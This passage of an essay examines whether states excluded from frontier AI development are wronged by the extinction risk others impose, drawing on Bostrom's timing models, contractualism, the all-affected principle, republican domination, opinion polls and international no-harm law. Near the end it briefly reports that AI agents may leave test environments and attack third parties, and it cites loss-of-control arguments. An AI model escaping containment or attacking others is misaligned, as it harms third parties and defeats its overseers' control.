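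They direct the argument at actors who care at least somewhat about fairness, and they warn against applying it clumsily. Innovators who had to pay for all the risks they create but got no credit for the benefits they spread might give up useful work. But they expect sharing wealth to become cheap. If superintelligence made the world economy 50 to 75 times larger than it was in 2017, 5% of its output would pay everyone on Earth $40,000 a year. A rich enough state could transform the lives of the poor with 0.1% of its output, so whether it gave anything would matter much more than whether it gave 1% or 10%.

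On this argument, the girl in Azerbaijan has a claim to money but no claim to be asked about the risk. It is also doubtful that she would get the money. Bostrom and colleagues themselves think that whoever first builds superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, and no court could hold a state with that advantage to an old promise. Her share would then depend on the winner's goodwill, which makes it worth less as compensation for the risk she bears today than an enforceable share of the same size.

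### A fair exchange of risks

Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher, thinks it is a mistake to judge risks one at a time. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), he starts from a presumptive right not to bear risks from other people's actions, then looks for exceptions. He considers it acceptable to expose someone to a risk only if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.

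Traffic more or less passes this test. Roads bring a pedestrian food and ambulances, even though she gains nothing from the particular car that might hit her. She may also drive on them herself and expose others to risk. Each person is allowed to impose small risks on others in exchange for letting others do the same.

Frontier AI involves no such exchange. A farmer in Bolivia imposes no comparable risk on an engineer in Seattle, and a two-tier regime is meant to stop her government from ever doing so. The arrangement could still be to her advantage if AI brings her better medicine and a richer country to sell to. So Hansson's test doesn't rule out frontier AI, but the states permitted to develop it would have to show that the benefits reach her and that the division is fair.

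They might answer that AI is only one part of a much larger exchange. Bolivia imports vaccines and telephones that others took risks to develop, and its own emissions add slightly to everybody's climate risk. The test is easy to pass if the "system" covers the whole world economy but hard if it covers only frontier AI, and there seems to be no neutral way to decide where one system ends. Still, a state that relies on the wide version has to count the harms it has imposed on others, such as its carbon dioxide emissions, along with benefits such as the vaccines it once exported.

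### What a person loses when nothing happens

A risk that never leads to harm still seems to take something from the person exposed to it. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues in *Imposing Risk* (2017) that she loses safe options, and with them some of her autonomy. He compares imposing a risk to laying a trap on a path. A walker who happens to go another way is unhurt, but she has still lost a safe route.

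People can avoid many risks that others impose on them once they know about them. Someone who fears a chemical plant can pay to move to another town, but the Bolivian farmer would face the risk of human extinction from AI in any country or occupation. In this respect AI is worse than nearly any industrial hazard. Her complaint that her life depends on the decisions of foreign governments is separate, because it concerns their power over her more than her safety.

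Oberdiek's account is weak here because the loss of safety looks small when it is spread so evenly across a person's options. Each option has become 0.1% a year less safe, and she would probably choose the same one as before. Successful AI might also give her new options. To decide how much safety a person may demand, Oberdiek turns to contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

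### Prospects or outcomes

T. M. Scanlon set out the best-known version of contractualism in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He compares individuals' objections one by one, so many people's small gains cannot together outweigh the objection of one person who stands to lose her life. Contractualists disagree about whether to compare objections *ex ante*, based on each person's prospects before the risk is run, or *ex post*, based on how people end up.

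Johann Frick, who defends the ex ante approach in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless doctors vaccinate them. One vaccine is sure to save every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The other gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of full health and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. The second vaccine offers every child better prospects beforehand, but about a thousand children will die, and each of them has a far weightier objection than a child with a paralysed leg would have. Ex post reasoning therefore favours the first vaccine. Frick prefers the second because doctors could justify it to each child in terms of her own interests.

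Applied to AI, the ex ante test is stricter than a calculation of humanity's total gain. To be permitted to develop AI, a state would have to show that the gamble is a good one for the girl in Azerbaijan, given her own prospects. A very good gamble for Californians could not make up for a bad one for her. The ex post test is stricter still, and probably too strict. In one possible outcome, eight billion people die. If their objections count in full however unlikely that outcome is, no one may build frontier AI. But by the same reasoning no one may fly an aeroplane either, so the test leads back to the unacceptable principle from the beginning.

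Extinction also differs from the risky vaccine, where ex post reasoning is attractive because about a thousand children will almost certainly die so that the rest can walk. If eight billion people each faced a separate 1 in 1,000 annual chance of death, about 8 million would die every year. If they all shared a single 1 in 1,000 chance, either everyone would die or no one would, and in 999 years out of 1,000 no one would. Each person's prospects are the same in both cases. Some people may find the shared risk fairer because nobody dies for another's benefit. Others will think it much worse because extinction would end human history and leave nobody to learn from the mistake. Contractualism can't easily account for this second view, because it is based only on the objections of individuals.

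### Who says that humanity must consent

None of these theories requires permission from every exposed person, but writers on AI sometimes make that stronger claim. Rost (2026) reports in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, citing two works, that prominent researchers regard superintelligence without explicit consent from all of humanity as "an impermissible imposition".

The first is the physicist Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), whose subtitle Rost incorrectly gives as "ASI without humanity's consent is theft" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). Aguirre calls for closing "the gates" to superintelligence and to AI that matches human experts at everything while acting on its own. His chapter against building such AI argues from social upheaval, war between great powers and loss of control. In a note, he says that nearly all of humanity has no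 part in the discussion, calls this "deeply wrong" and urges the people affected to demand to be let in. He later allows that people might one day decide to build such systems, with deep scientific understanding and after "meaningful global inclusive discussion". This standard is much weaker than consent, because people can take part in a discussion and still have the decision go against them.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, whoever builds it. If they are right, consent hardly matters, because even a unanimous world referendum in favour of superintelligence would not make it any safer.

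The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a closer match, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, in October 2025. Rost says it has more than 133,000 signatories. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in", which requires more than discussion but less than unanimity. The statement does not specify whose public has to buy in, so strong support in the United States and China might satisfy a signatory in Boston but not one in Lagos.

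Imposing a risk cannot require literal consent from everyone exposed to it, because any single person could then block AI development. That requirement would also rule out alternatives such as delay, since a dying patient has not agreed to wait another twenty years for a cure.

This does not exempt the permitted states from premise 3, which is only that the people exposed have not consented. Agreeing to a risk involves knowing about it and having some way to refuse, so we can't infer agreement from the fact that hundreds of millions of these people use chatbots or that their governments buy AI services. A woman in Jakarta who never uses a chatbot runs the same risk as her neighbour who uses one all day, so her neighbour's subscription is not evidence that either of them accepts it.

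### What delay costs

The permitted states' best justification for imposing the risk is the potential benefit. Nick Bostrom, who helped devise the example of the girl in Azerbaijan, makes the fullest case for it in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He rejects the analogy with Russian roulette and instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. He argues that doing nothing is also dangerous, because about 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure their diseases and even reverse ageing.

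He counts only the interests of people now alive, and his simplest model compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes, everyone could keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

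(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33%.

The 97% figure is the risk at which launching stops offering more expected years of life than never launching. Expected years of life is a crude measure, and Bostrom does not say that people should accept a risk that high. In his more realistic models the risk falls as safety research continues, so waiting has some value. In most of them, the best course is to develop the capability quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, because he expects safety work to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system. He adds that his analysis does not by itself support any policy.

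Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, treats *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic predicted that people would remember the surgery metaphor and forget how many moral and practical problems the calculation assumes away. The reply was that the interests of existing people may be one part of a more complex moral view, and that it makes sense to study each part separately. That is fair, and those interests matter a great deal to an excluded state, because its citizens are among the people who die while others delay AI development.

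We can roughly estimate how many lives a delay would lose without using the full model. About 170,000 people die each day, which adds up to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of humanity. Suppose superintelligence would prevent all these deaths from the day of its launch. Then delaying the launch by a year saves lives overall only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. If the risk starts at 1%, the extra year would have to remove most of it, so someone who accepts that figure has a real argument for hurrying. If the risk starts at 10%, the year only has to reduce it to a little over 9%.

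The supposition strongly favors the case for haste, since no technology ends all deaths on its first day. Bostrom's later models favor it in another way, by using a constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year before superintelligence arrives, which fits an average of 40 remaining years of life. The actual rate is about 1 in 130 a year (170,000 deaths a day among eight billion people), because most people alive today are young and will die later. For a delay of a few years, the models therefore count about three times as many deaths as would occur.

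Aguirre grants that slower cures are "a real cost". He still thinks the comparison strongly favours delay, because almost everyone can still benefit after a delay and perhaps no one can after a disaster. He also expects doctors and biologists with powerful but limited AI tools to achieve most of what people hope for from superintelligence. If he is right, forgoing superintelligence would not cause most of the 62 million deaths. His expectation seems more likely to hold for particular diseases than for ageing, the source of nearly all the extra years in Bostrom's model.

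### What the excluded would get

Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch, which is awkward for critics of the permitted states. Poor countries have younger populations than rich ones, but their people still have fewer years left to live on average. Judged by self-interest alone, a typical citizen of an excluded state might therefore have reason to accept a higher risk than a typical Californian.

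That depends on her actually receiving the cures. Bostrom says that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, but leaves the matter outside the scope of his paper. His simple model needs only one addition to include it. Let *f* be the chance that an excluded person gets the benefit after a successful launch, and assume that otherwise she lives out her 40 years as before. The launch then raises her life expectancy if

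(1 − x) × (40 + 1,360f) > 40

or, if the benefit is 20 extra years, if (1 − x) × (40 + 20f) > 40. The table gives the highest risk of extinction at which she still comes out ahead.

| Her chance of getting the benefit | Benefit: a life of 1,400 more years | Benefit: 20 extra years |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 97% | 33% |
| 1 in 10 | 77% | 4.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 25% | 0.5% |
| None | 0% | 0% |

Anyone who expects lives of 1,400 years can justify an enormous risk to the excluded, even if few of them will share in the result. With the more modest benefit, whether the risk is acceptable depends on how likely the excluded are to share the benefit. At a 1 in 10 chance, the highest acceptable risk falls to 4.8%, slightly below the 5% that the median AI researcher gave for extinction or something similarly bad. A person who is sure to get nothing should accept no risk, because she can only lose.

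Experience with medicines suggests something between the extremes. Effective combination treatment for HIV became available in rich countries in 1996, but ten years later most of the Africans who needed it still didn't have it. Treatment did eventually reach them, largely because foreign governments paid for it. Many of the people who needed the drugs died during those ten years, so the delay mattered far more to them than it would to someone who will live for centuries.

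### Whether a benefit can replace consent

The surgery comparison leaves out the fact that in real surgery the patient decides. Even if a surgeon is certain, and right, that an operation is in a patient's interest, he needs her agreement if she is awake and able to choose. He can operate without it if she is unconscious, he cannot wait, and he knows of no objection. The expected benefit then substitutes for consent because he cannot ask her.

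Humanity resembles an unconscious patient in that nobody can ask eight billion people individually for consent and expose only those who agree to the risk. But governments are easy to ask, and several have already objected. There is also no clear emergency. Even the faster death rate in Bostrom's models leaves time to pause for months or years before deployment, and a state that can pause to test a system can also use that time to consult other governments.

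Supporters of developing advanced AI have a strong answer to the objection that not everyone has consented to the risk. The risk falls on everyone or no one, so each person's refusal also binds others. A man dying of cancer in Nairobi might gladly accept a 5% risk of extinction for a chance of a cure, and people who refuse on their own behalf also refuse on his. One reply is that cancer would kill him, whereas an American laboratory that built a disastrous AI would have caused the deaths itself, and many moral theories treat causing a death as worse than failing to prevent one. But this reply defends a state that merely declines to build AI better than one that forbids others to build it, because the latter would be stopping a possible rescuer. Neither going ahead nor stopping has everyone's consent, so the lack of consent cannot by itself decide between them.

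It still matters who does the calculating, because a foreign government that works out the odds on a person's behalf learns something about her interests but not whether she agrees to the risk. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once, even with $10,000 added to make it a favourable bet. Some of his models allow for such caution, and they then recommend longer waits. He also warns that a person's interests, as he measures them, may differ from what she says she wants. She may disagree about the risk, or care about grandchildren who have more years to lose.

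The state imposing the risk may also have different interests from the person exposed to it. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to accept more risk. Bostrom's reasoning also implies that older people should want an earlier launch, and so accept more risk. The presidents of the United States and China are 80 and 73, while half of humanity is younger than about 31. This is a reason not to let either president judge alone what risk is worth taking, even if neither is thinking of his own lifespan.

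A permitted state that sincerely relied on the benefit to excluded states could write their share into a treaty, provide part of it in advance, and ask their governments whether they accept the risk on those terms. If some governments agreed, premise 3 would no longer hold for their states, at least as far as a government can speak for its people. A government that refused might be overestimating the danger or underestimating the cures, but the permitted state would then have to make that case to it and could no longer assume its agreement.

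## Whether bearing the risk gives a right to take part in the decision

The victim of a wrong can usually demand compensation or an end to the conduct, but not a share in controlling it. Someone injured by a careless driver, for example, can claim damages but has no right to help decide where he drives next. Premise 5, that the wrong entitles people to share control of frontier AI or to have it ended, therefore needs its own argument. Democratic theorists have tried to base one on the fact that a decision affects people, and republican philosophers on the power that the decision-maker holds over them.

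### Everyone whom a decision affects

The all-affected principle dates back at least to the law code of the Roman emperor Justinian, which contained the maxim that what touches all similarly must be approved by all (Fung and Gray 2024, *The All-Affected Principle*). In 1970, the American political scientist Robert Dahl gave the modern version, which says that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to take part in that government. He thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he immediately listed its awkward results. For example, a friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections because the outcome mattered so much to them.

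Dahl found this troubling, but Fung and Gray think it may be a strength. They discuss a novel by Neal Stephenson in which a billionaire cools the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere from Texas. This gives some countries a milder climate and others worse storms. Foreigners have no lawful way to influence him, so several governments send spies and one sends soldiers. Frontier AI is similar in that private developers build it, its effects reach everywhere, and the developers' home governments mostly leave them alone.

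The principle is hard to apply. Frederick Whelan pointed out in *Democratic Theory and the Boundary Problem* (1983) that a people cannot decide by vote who belongs to it, because it would first have to know who may vote on that question. Looking at who is affected doesn't obviously help, since that depends on the result. Everyone in Lima bears the risk of a training run if Congress allows it but not if Congress bans it, so no one can tell before the vote whether they should be among the voters.

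The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) for including everyone whom any possible decision could affect. He accepted that in practice this means giving everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on nearly everything. Where that is impractical, he proposed that states compensate the outsiders they affect, under international law. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* agrees that Goodin's reading of the principle is the only coherent one, but objects that the principle then no longer serves its original purpose of drawing a line around each group of voters.

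That objection matters less here, because nobody needs to draw such a line for a risk that falls on everyone. A more serious objection is that the principle covers far too much. When the American central bank raises interest rates, borrowers in Lagos pay more, but few people would give them a vote on the decision. Defenders can restrict the principle to vital interests, which frontier AI clearly affects. They must also decide whether it covers actual, probable or merely possible effects, a question Angell and Huseby (2020) raise in *The All Affected Principle*. If only actual effects count, the people of Lima would have no right to a say until the catastrophe happened. The principle is therefore useful against catastrophic risk only if it includes possible effects, perhaps above some minimum probability, and people who disagree about the probability will disagree about who is included.

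Goodin has since made a more practical proposal in a chapter of Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024). He argues that states defined electorates by territory because neighbours used to be the people who affected one another's lives most. Distance is now a poor guide to who those people are. Where a state's laws affect foreigners only in some matters, he suggests giving them a vote on those matters alone, much as a federation decides some matters centrally and others locally. Under such an arrangement, a Peruvian could vote on the licence for an AI training run in Tennessee but not on the state's schools.

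Fung and Gray count other ways of having a say besides voting, such as a right to speak before a council or a duty on decision-makers to study how their choices affect outsiders. The all-affected principle therefore gives an excluded state a good case for some influence, but a state that wants a veto needs further arguments.

### Affected, or only commanded

Many theorists think a government owes a vote to the people it forces to obey its laws, because voting makes that force legitimate. On this view, often called the all-subjected principle, being affected by a decision isn't enough to give someone a vote on it. Training an AI system in Tennessee may put people in Lima at risk, but it doesn't force them to obey any laws. They may have a strong complaint about safety, which diplomats or courts could take up, but not about being governed without a vote.

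The political theorist Arash Abizadeh argues that the principle includes foreigners, though it may seem to exclude them. In *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008), he concluded that a democracy has no right to control its borders unilaterally, because border guards use force against foreigners. In *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion* (2010), a reply to the British philosopher David Miller, he restated the claim that foreigners subject to a border regime have a right to take part in making it. Miller thinks a closed border isn't coercive, because it prevents someone from doing one thing and leaves her other options open, rather than forcing her to do a particular thing.

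Their dispute bears on the two-tier regime because the United States claims authority over foreign companies through its export law. A Taiwanese or Dutch firm that relies on American technology may need a licence from Washington before it sells certain chips or machines to a third country. If Abizadeh is right, the people bound by such rules have a claim to help make them, while Miller could answer that the rules only prevent a sale. Either way, subjection might justify giving excluded states a say over the rules that keep them from building, but it gives them no say over their original complaint, the risk from the states that do build.

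### The rejected suitors

Robert Nozick gave the best-known counterexample to the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he imagines four men who propose to the same woman. Her choice will change all their lives, perhaps more than any election will, but Nozick argues that this doesn't give the men a right to vote on whom she marries.

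Nozick's example of the rejected suitor shows that being deeply affected by a decision is not enough to give someone a say in it, but it is less clear that this holds for threats to life. A person killed by an AI system loses something that was already hers, whereas the suitor had no right to what he hoped for. Nozick recognised this difference. He set aside acts that violate people's rights, such as assault and theft, before asking whether people have a right to a say in what affects them, and he doubted that any decisions remained for which the question would arise.

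A threat to life therefore differs from a refusal of marriage, but on Nozick's view it gives the threatened person a right that the other person stop or pay compensation, not a right to vote. That seems correct in simple cases. A woman who wakes to find a man playing Russian roulette on her wants him to stop, rather than to have one of two votes on whether he pulls the trigger again.

If frontier AI may impose some level of risk without consent, someone has to decide what level, with which precautions and in return for which benefits. Expert estimates of the danger differ too widely to settle these questions. If the state developing the AI answers them alone, it is judging its own case, and it has a great deal to gain from a lenient answer. This seems a better argument for giving the states at risk a right to take part than the fact that the decision affects them. In Nozick's example, a woman's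 choice of husband affects her suitors, but they have no such complaint because she isn't deciding how much danger she may put them in.

The argument that the builder should not make the final judgment supports an impartial court as much as it supports an electorate. No such court exists for frontier AI, and the states it would judge are the ones that would have to set it up.

### Depending on another's will

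The republican tradition in political philosophy, whose leading contemporary defender is Philip Pettit, objects instead to domination, which means that someone else holds unchecked power over a person's choices. Its standard example is a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes. The master may never interfere, but he could change his mind at any time, and the slave could do nothing about it. Republicans say that the slave is unfree even if the master never uses his power.

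*Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) applies this idea to risk. One of its cases comes from Chandler, Arizona, where Google was testing self-driving cars in 2018. Some residents threw rocks at the cars and slashed their tyres. One car had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, whose mother complained, "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test." The boy was unhurt, but according to Maheshwari and Nyholm, the family objected to having their safety depend on a company's choices, with no means of contesting them.

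Three features make a risk dominating on this account:

- The person who imposes the risk has power over the person who bears it, usually without the reverse being true.
- The person who bears it cannot escape without a heavy cost.
- The power is arbitrary, meaning that whoever holds it can use it at will and with impunity, because the people subject to it do not control it.

These conditions are all matters of degree, and frontier AI meets each to a high degree. Bolivia cannot impose a comparable risk on the United States. Its people could not escape human extinction by moving elsewhere. American and Chinese developers face some checks from their own governments, customers and investors, but Bolivians control none of these.

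The argument has two advantages for an excluded state. First, the state can object before any harm occurs, since a company that is careful this year may have a different chief executive, or answer to a different president, next year. Second, the argument depends less on the size of the risk than most theories of wrongful risk do. Someone who thinks today's models are harmless may still object that a foreign company will decide, without asking her, whether to build a dangerous one.

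The objection to domination also explains why compensation is not enough. States permitted to develop advanced AI could pay every outsider for the risk and still choose the size of the next training run and the precautions, and they could stop paying. Maheshwari and Nyholm point out that a person may remain dominated after receiving compensation, and they suggest giving people who bear a risk a role in deciding about it. That role has to be ongoing, because consent to one model does not cover its successor, which may be far more capable, and a builder that had to consult outsiders only once could ignore their next objection. Goodin's fallback of paying outsiders under international law fails by this standard, even if the payments are generous.

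Critics can object that the domination account condemns too much, since anyone who throws a frisbee in a park slightly endangers passers-by at his own discretion. Maheshwari and Nyholm answer that such risks do involve some domination, but that the benefits of ordinary life can outweigh it. They don't think the future benefits of driverless cars outweigh the Chandler family's complaint. But they offer no scale for weighing the two, and a state allowed to develop AI will say that cures for cancer matter more than driverless taxis. The account seems to establish a serious objection that somebody must answer, but to leave open whether the benefits of AI could answer it.

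Ending domination also does not require giving each exposed state the final say. Pettit (2004), in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, describes democracy as giving power to public reasons, the considerations that everyone in a debate accepts as relevant. When those reasons don't settle an issue, people may still find a fair way to decide it, such as a majority vote of representatives or a ruling by an impartial umpire. An excluded state could lose under such a procedure without being dominated, provided that its objections counted and the AI's builder was not the umpire. A state with unchecked power to block AI would itself dominate others. For example, a man in Nairobi whose only hope is a cure that AI might find would depend on that state's will.

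### Equal danger, unequal stakes

In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), the philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey propose that each person's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. The principle covers every decision, from scratching one's nose, where one person has the whole stake, to pushing the nuclear button. Equal votes are a special case, suitable when stakes are roughly equal. On their view, strong feelings do not count as a stake. Experts, such as AI engineers, may try to persuade voters but get no extra votes for their expertise, because knowing how a system works confers no right to represent other people's interests.

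Extinction would kill everyone, so the stakes look about as equal as they could be, and the natural rule is to weight states by population. The UN's 2024 projections put the 2025 population at 347 million in the United States, 1.42 billion in China and 8.23 billion worldwide. The United States and China would together have 21% of the weight, and the United States alone about 4%. India would have nearly 18%, more than either permitted state.

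People who face equal danger can still have unequal stakes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey define a stake as the difference that choosing one option over another makes to a person's interests, including what she might gain. Suppose a project carries a 1% risk of extinction, which is an expected loss of 0.4 years for someone with 40 years left to live. Suppose also that its benefits are worth an expected 2 years to each American and Chinese person but only 0.1 years to everyone else. The net stake is then an expected gain of 1.6 years for each American and Chinese person and an expected loss of 0.3 years for everyone else.

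If everyone votes in their own interest and has an equal vote, the outsiders stop the project by 79% to 21%. When votes are proportional to stakes, it goes ahead by 59% to 41%, because 1.76 billion people with 1.6 votes each outweigh 6.47 billion with 0.3 each. Even more strangely, proportional voting would give a person whose expected gain equaled her expected loss no vote on whether to risk her life.

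Brighouse and Fleurbaey's rule weights each person's vote by how much she stands to gain or lose. The votes in favour then add up all the gains and the votes against add up all the losses, so the weighted majority always picks the option with the greater total benefit. Brighouse and Fleurbaey count this theorem in favour of their rule, but it means that the rule reproduces the calculation of total gain that contractualists reject.

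The theorem allows the weights to favour people who are worse off. If a year lost by an outsider counted twice as much as a year gained by an insider, the outsiders would win by 58% to 42%. Brighouse and Fleurbaey insist that any measure of stakes must come from a theory of justice, and a theory that gave special weight to staying alive would bring the result closer to a headcount. But states that disagree about justice will then disagree about how to weight their votes. A headcount is cruder, but neither side can enlarge its share by claiming that AI will make it rich.

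### Who may speak for the exposed

Eight billion people cannot all negotiate over a training run, so someone has to represent them. Governments are the obvious candidates because they already sign treaties and have officials who could read a safety report. They are imperfect representatives, however, because many are autocratic. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research group that rates political systems, classed 72% of the world's people as living under autocracies in 2024, including the people of India, whose government rejects the label. If autocratic governments were excluded, most of the people who bear the risk would have no representative.

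For people who cannot represent themselves, such as young children, Brighouse and Fleurbaey would choose the trustee most likely to take proper account of their interests. Adults under a dictatorship are capable of representing themselves, so an unelected government is at best a stand-in until someone can ask them. Its objection to the risk probably deserves more credit than its consent. A dictator and his family would die in an extinction too, so when he objects to the danger, his interests and his people's largely coincide. Their interests may differ when he accepts the danger in return for chips or surveillance software. However, a ruler who expects AI to help his opponents may object for reasons unrelated to safety.

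An elected government doesn't have a mandate on frontier AI if it campaigned on other issues, such as prices, and voters in Brazil or Kenya chose their governments mainly for reasons other than AI. Giving each state an equal say also wouldn't give each person an equal say, since Tuvalu has about 10,000 inhabitants and India has 1.46 billion.

Organisers could instead ask people directly. In 2021 the Global Assembly, a project linked to that year's UN climate conference, brought together 100 people chosen by lottery from around the world to discuss the climate crisis. A similar assembly on AI could hear evidence from developers and their critics, and its members would not answer to a government that wanted chips. But they could not commit their countries to anything, so an assembly would be more useful for checking what governments claim their people want than for replacing governments in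 negotiations.

### What people say when pollsters ask them

Opinion polls could show what people in states with no say in AI development think of the risk, but most polls have surveyed people elsewhere. The best-known figures on superintelligence come from the United States. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, surveyed American adults in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The AI Policy Institute asked American voters to choose between policies in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation commissioned a survey in nine countries before the 2023 AI summit, but its questions were about testing "powerful AI", not superintelligence.

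| Survey | Who answered | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Not developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable | 64% in favour |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely US voters | Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful systems | 66% for standards, 21% for a ban |
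| Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, 2023 | The public in Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the US | Whether independent experts should test powerful AI | Agreement from 59% in Japan to 76% in Britain and Singapore |

The two American results are compatible, because a person can want superintelligence to wait for proof of safety and still choose standards over a ban when a pollster offers only those two. They also show that answers depend heavily on the options offered. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% of Americans think superhuman AI should never be developed, far fewer than the 64% who want to wait.

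Campaigners have also overstated poll results. In *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He appears to be relying on a finding that only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. The other 95% would include people who want a regulated race and people with no opinion.

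None of these surveys included anyone in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* describes a larger survey of nearly 14,000 people in the United States, Britain and seven other European countries. Surveys that cover more of the world tend to be about AI in general. Stanford HAI finds, across more than 30 countries, that people in Southeast Asia are the most optimistic and have the most trust in their own governments to regulate AI, while people in North America and Europe are more sceptical. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* similarly finds that people in China and India are often more positive than Americans and Britons.

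This is a reason for caution in claiming that excluded populations want frontier AI stopped. They may be more willing to run the risk than people in the permitted states, or they may be answering a different question. A woman in Jakarta who says AI does more good than harm may be thinking of translation and homework. A pollster could test these explanations by asking people in Jakarta, Lagos and Ohio the same question about superintelligence, with the same stated risk.

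The respondents in Ohio can also complain that they have little say. In the AI Policy Institute survey, voters preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, but voters do not decide what a company trains next. Americans can at least vote out a government that refuses to regulate, which Bolivians and Chinese citizens cannot do, but this gives them little control over a decision made inside a private company. Giving Bolivia a say over the United States would not increase that control, and it would do little for Bolivians if Washington had no control over its laboratories. The people of Chandler were American citizens with a vote in Arizona, yet according to Maheshwari and Nyholm, no law required anyone to consult them before the cars arrived.

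## What international law requires of a state whose activities endanger others

The no-harm rule in international law sometimes obliges a government to consult other governments before approving a dangerous activity.

### From a smelter to the climate

The International Court of Justice's *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025) traces the rule to a dispute about air pollution. During the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur fumes from a smelter at Trail, in western Canada, damaged farms and forests across the American border, and the two governments agreed to let a tribunal decide what Canada owed. The tribunal ruled in 1941 that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, provided there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. It held Canada responsible even though a private company ran the smelter,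 and it allowed the smelter to keep operating under limits on its emissions.

The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court for disputes between states, stated the rule more broadly in the Corfu Channel case of 1949. Two British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. The Court still held Albania liable for failing to warn the ships, because a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. It let Britain rely on indirect evidence because Albania controlled the place where direct evidence would have been, and it inferred from that evidence that Albania must have known about the mines. A state with no say in AI development would have the same difficulty getting direct evidence about a laboratory in California or Hangzhou.

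In the Pulp Mills case, decided in 2010, Argentina sued Uruguay over a mill on the river between them. The International Court of Justice said a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid significant damage to another state's environment. It found that Uruguay had failed to notify Argentina properly before authorising the mill, but that Argentina had not proved harmful pollution. The Court declared that Uruguay had broken its procedural duties but let it keep the mill.

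The International Court of Justice has held that states' duty to prevent harm to one another covers harm done through the climate. It rejected the argument, which some governments were making by 2025, that the duty covers only direct harm from one country to another, such as fumes that drift over a border. It also held that the duty exists even when many states and companies contribute to a danger and each state's share is hard to work out. Shares would be easier to work out for frontier AI, because only a few companies in two countries build most of it.

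AI also fits less well because the Court's recent wording is about harm to the environment, which might not cover a disaster that killed people without damaging the environment. A state worried about AI would do better to rely on the older cases, because the Trail tribunal also mentioned injury to persons and property, and the Corfu Channel judgment protects the rights of states in general.

### Reasonable care when nobody knows the odds

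The rule requires only due diligence, so a careful state could have a terrible accident without breaking it. According to the International Court of Justice, the required care rises with both the probability and the seriousness of the harm, and richer and more capable states must do more. Governments must pass suitable laws, enforce them against private operators and seek out the science they need to judge the risk. The Court also accepts non-binding texts as evidence of current standards, and these might include the non-binding declarations that governments signed at the AI summits.

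Scientific uncertainty does not excuse inaction. The Court adopted a test from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, under which a state fails to exercise due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". Such indications probably exist for AI. In the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, the United States and China themselves accepted that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm.

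But passing the test establishes only that a state owes some care. The Court called the standard for climate change "stringent" because the danger is beyond dispute. It relied on decades of reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. There is no comparable consensus about AI, and estimates of the chance that it causes extinction differ by more than a factor of ten. A permitted state could argue that due diligence requires it to fund research and test models, but not to slow down.

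That argument became harder to make in 2026. The Court held that new knowledge can raise the standard of care, and since that summer no government can credibly deny knowing that AI agents may leave a test environment and attack third parties. This is good evidence for a duty to contain hacking tests, but much weaker evidence for a duty to stop training, because the harm so far has been minor.

### The 2001 articles, step by step

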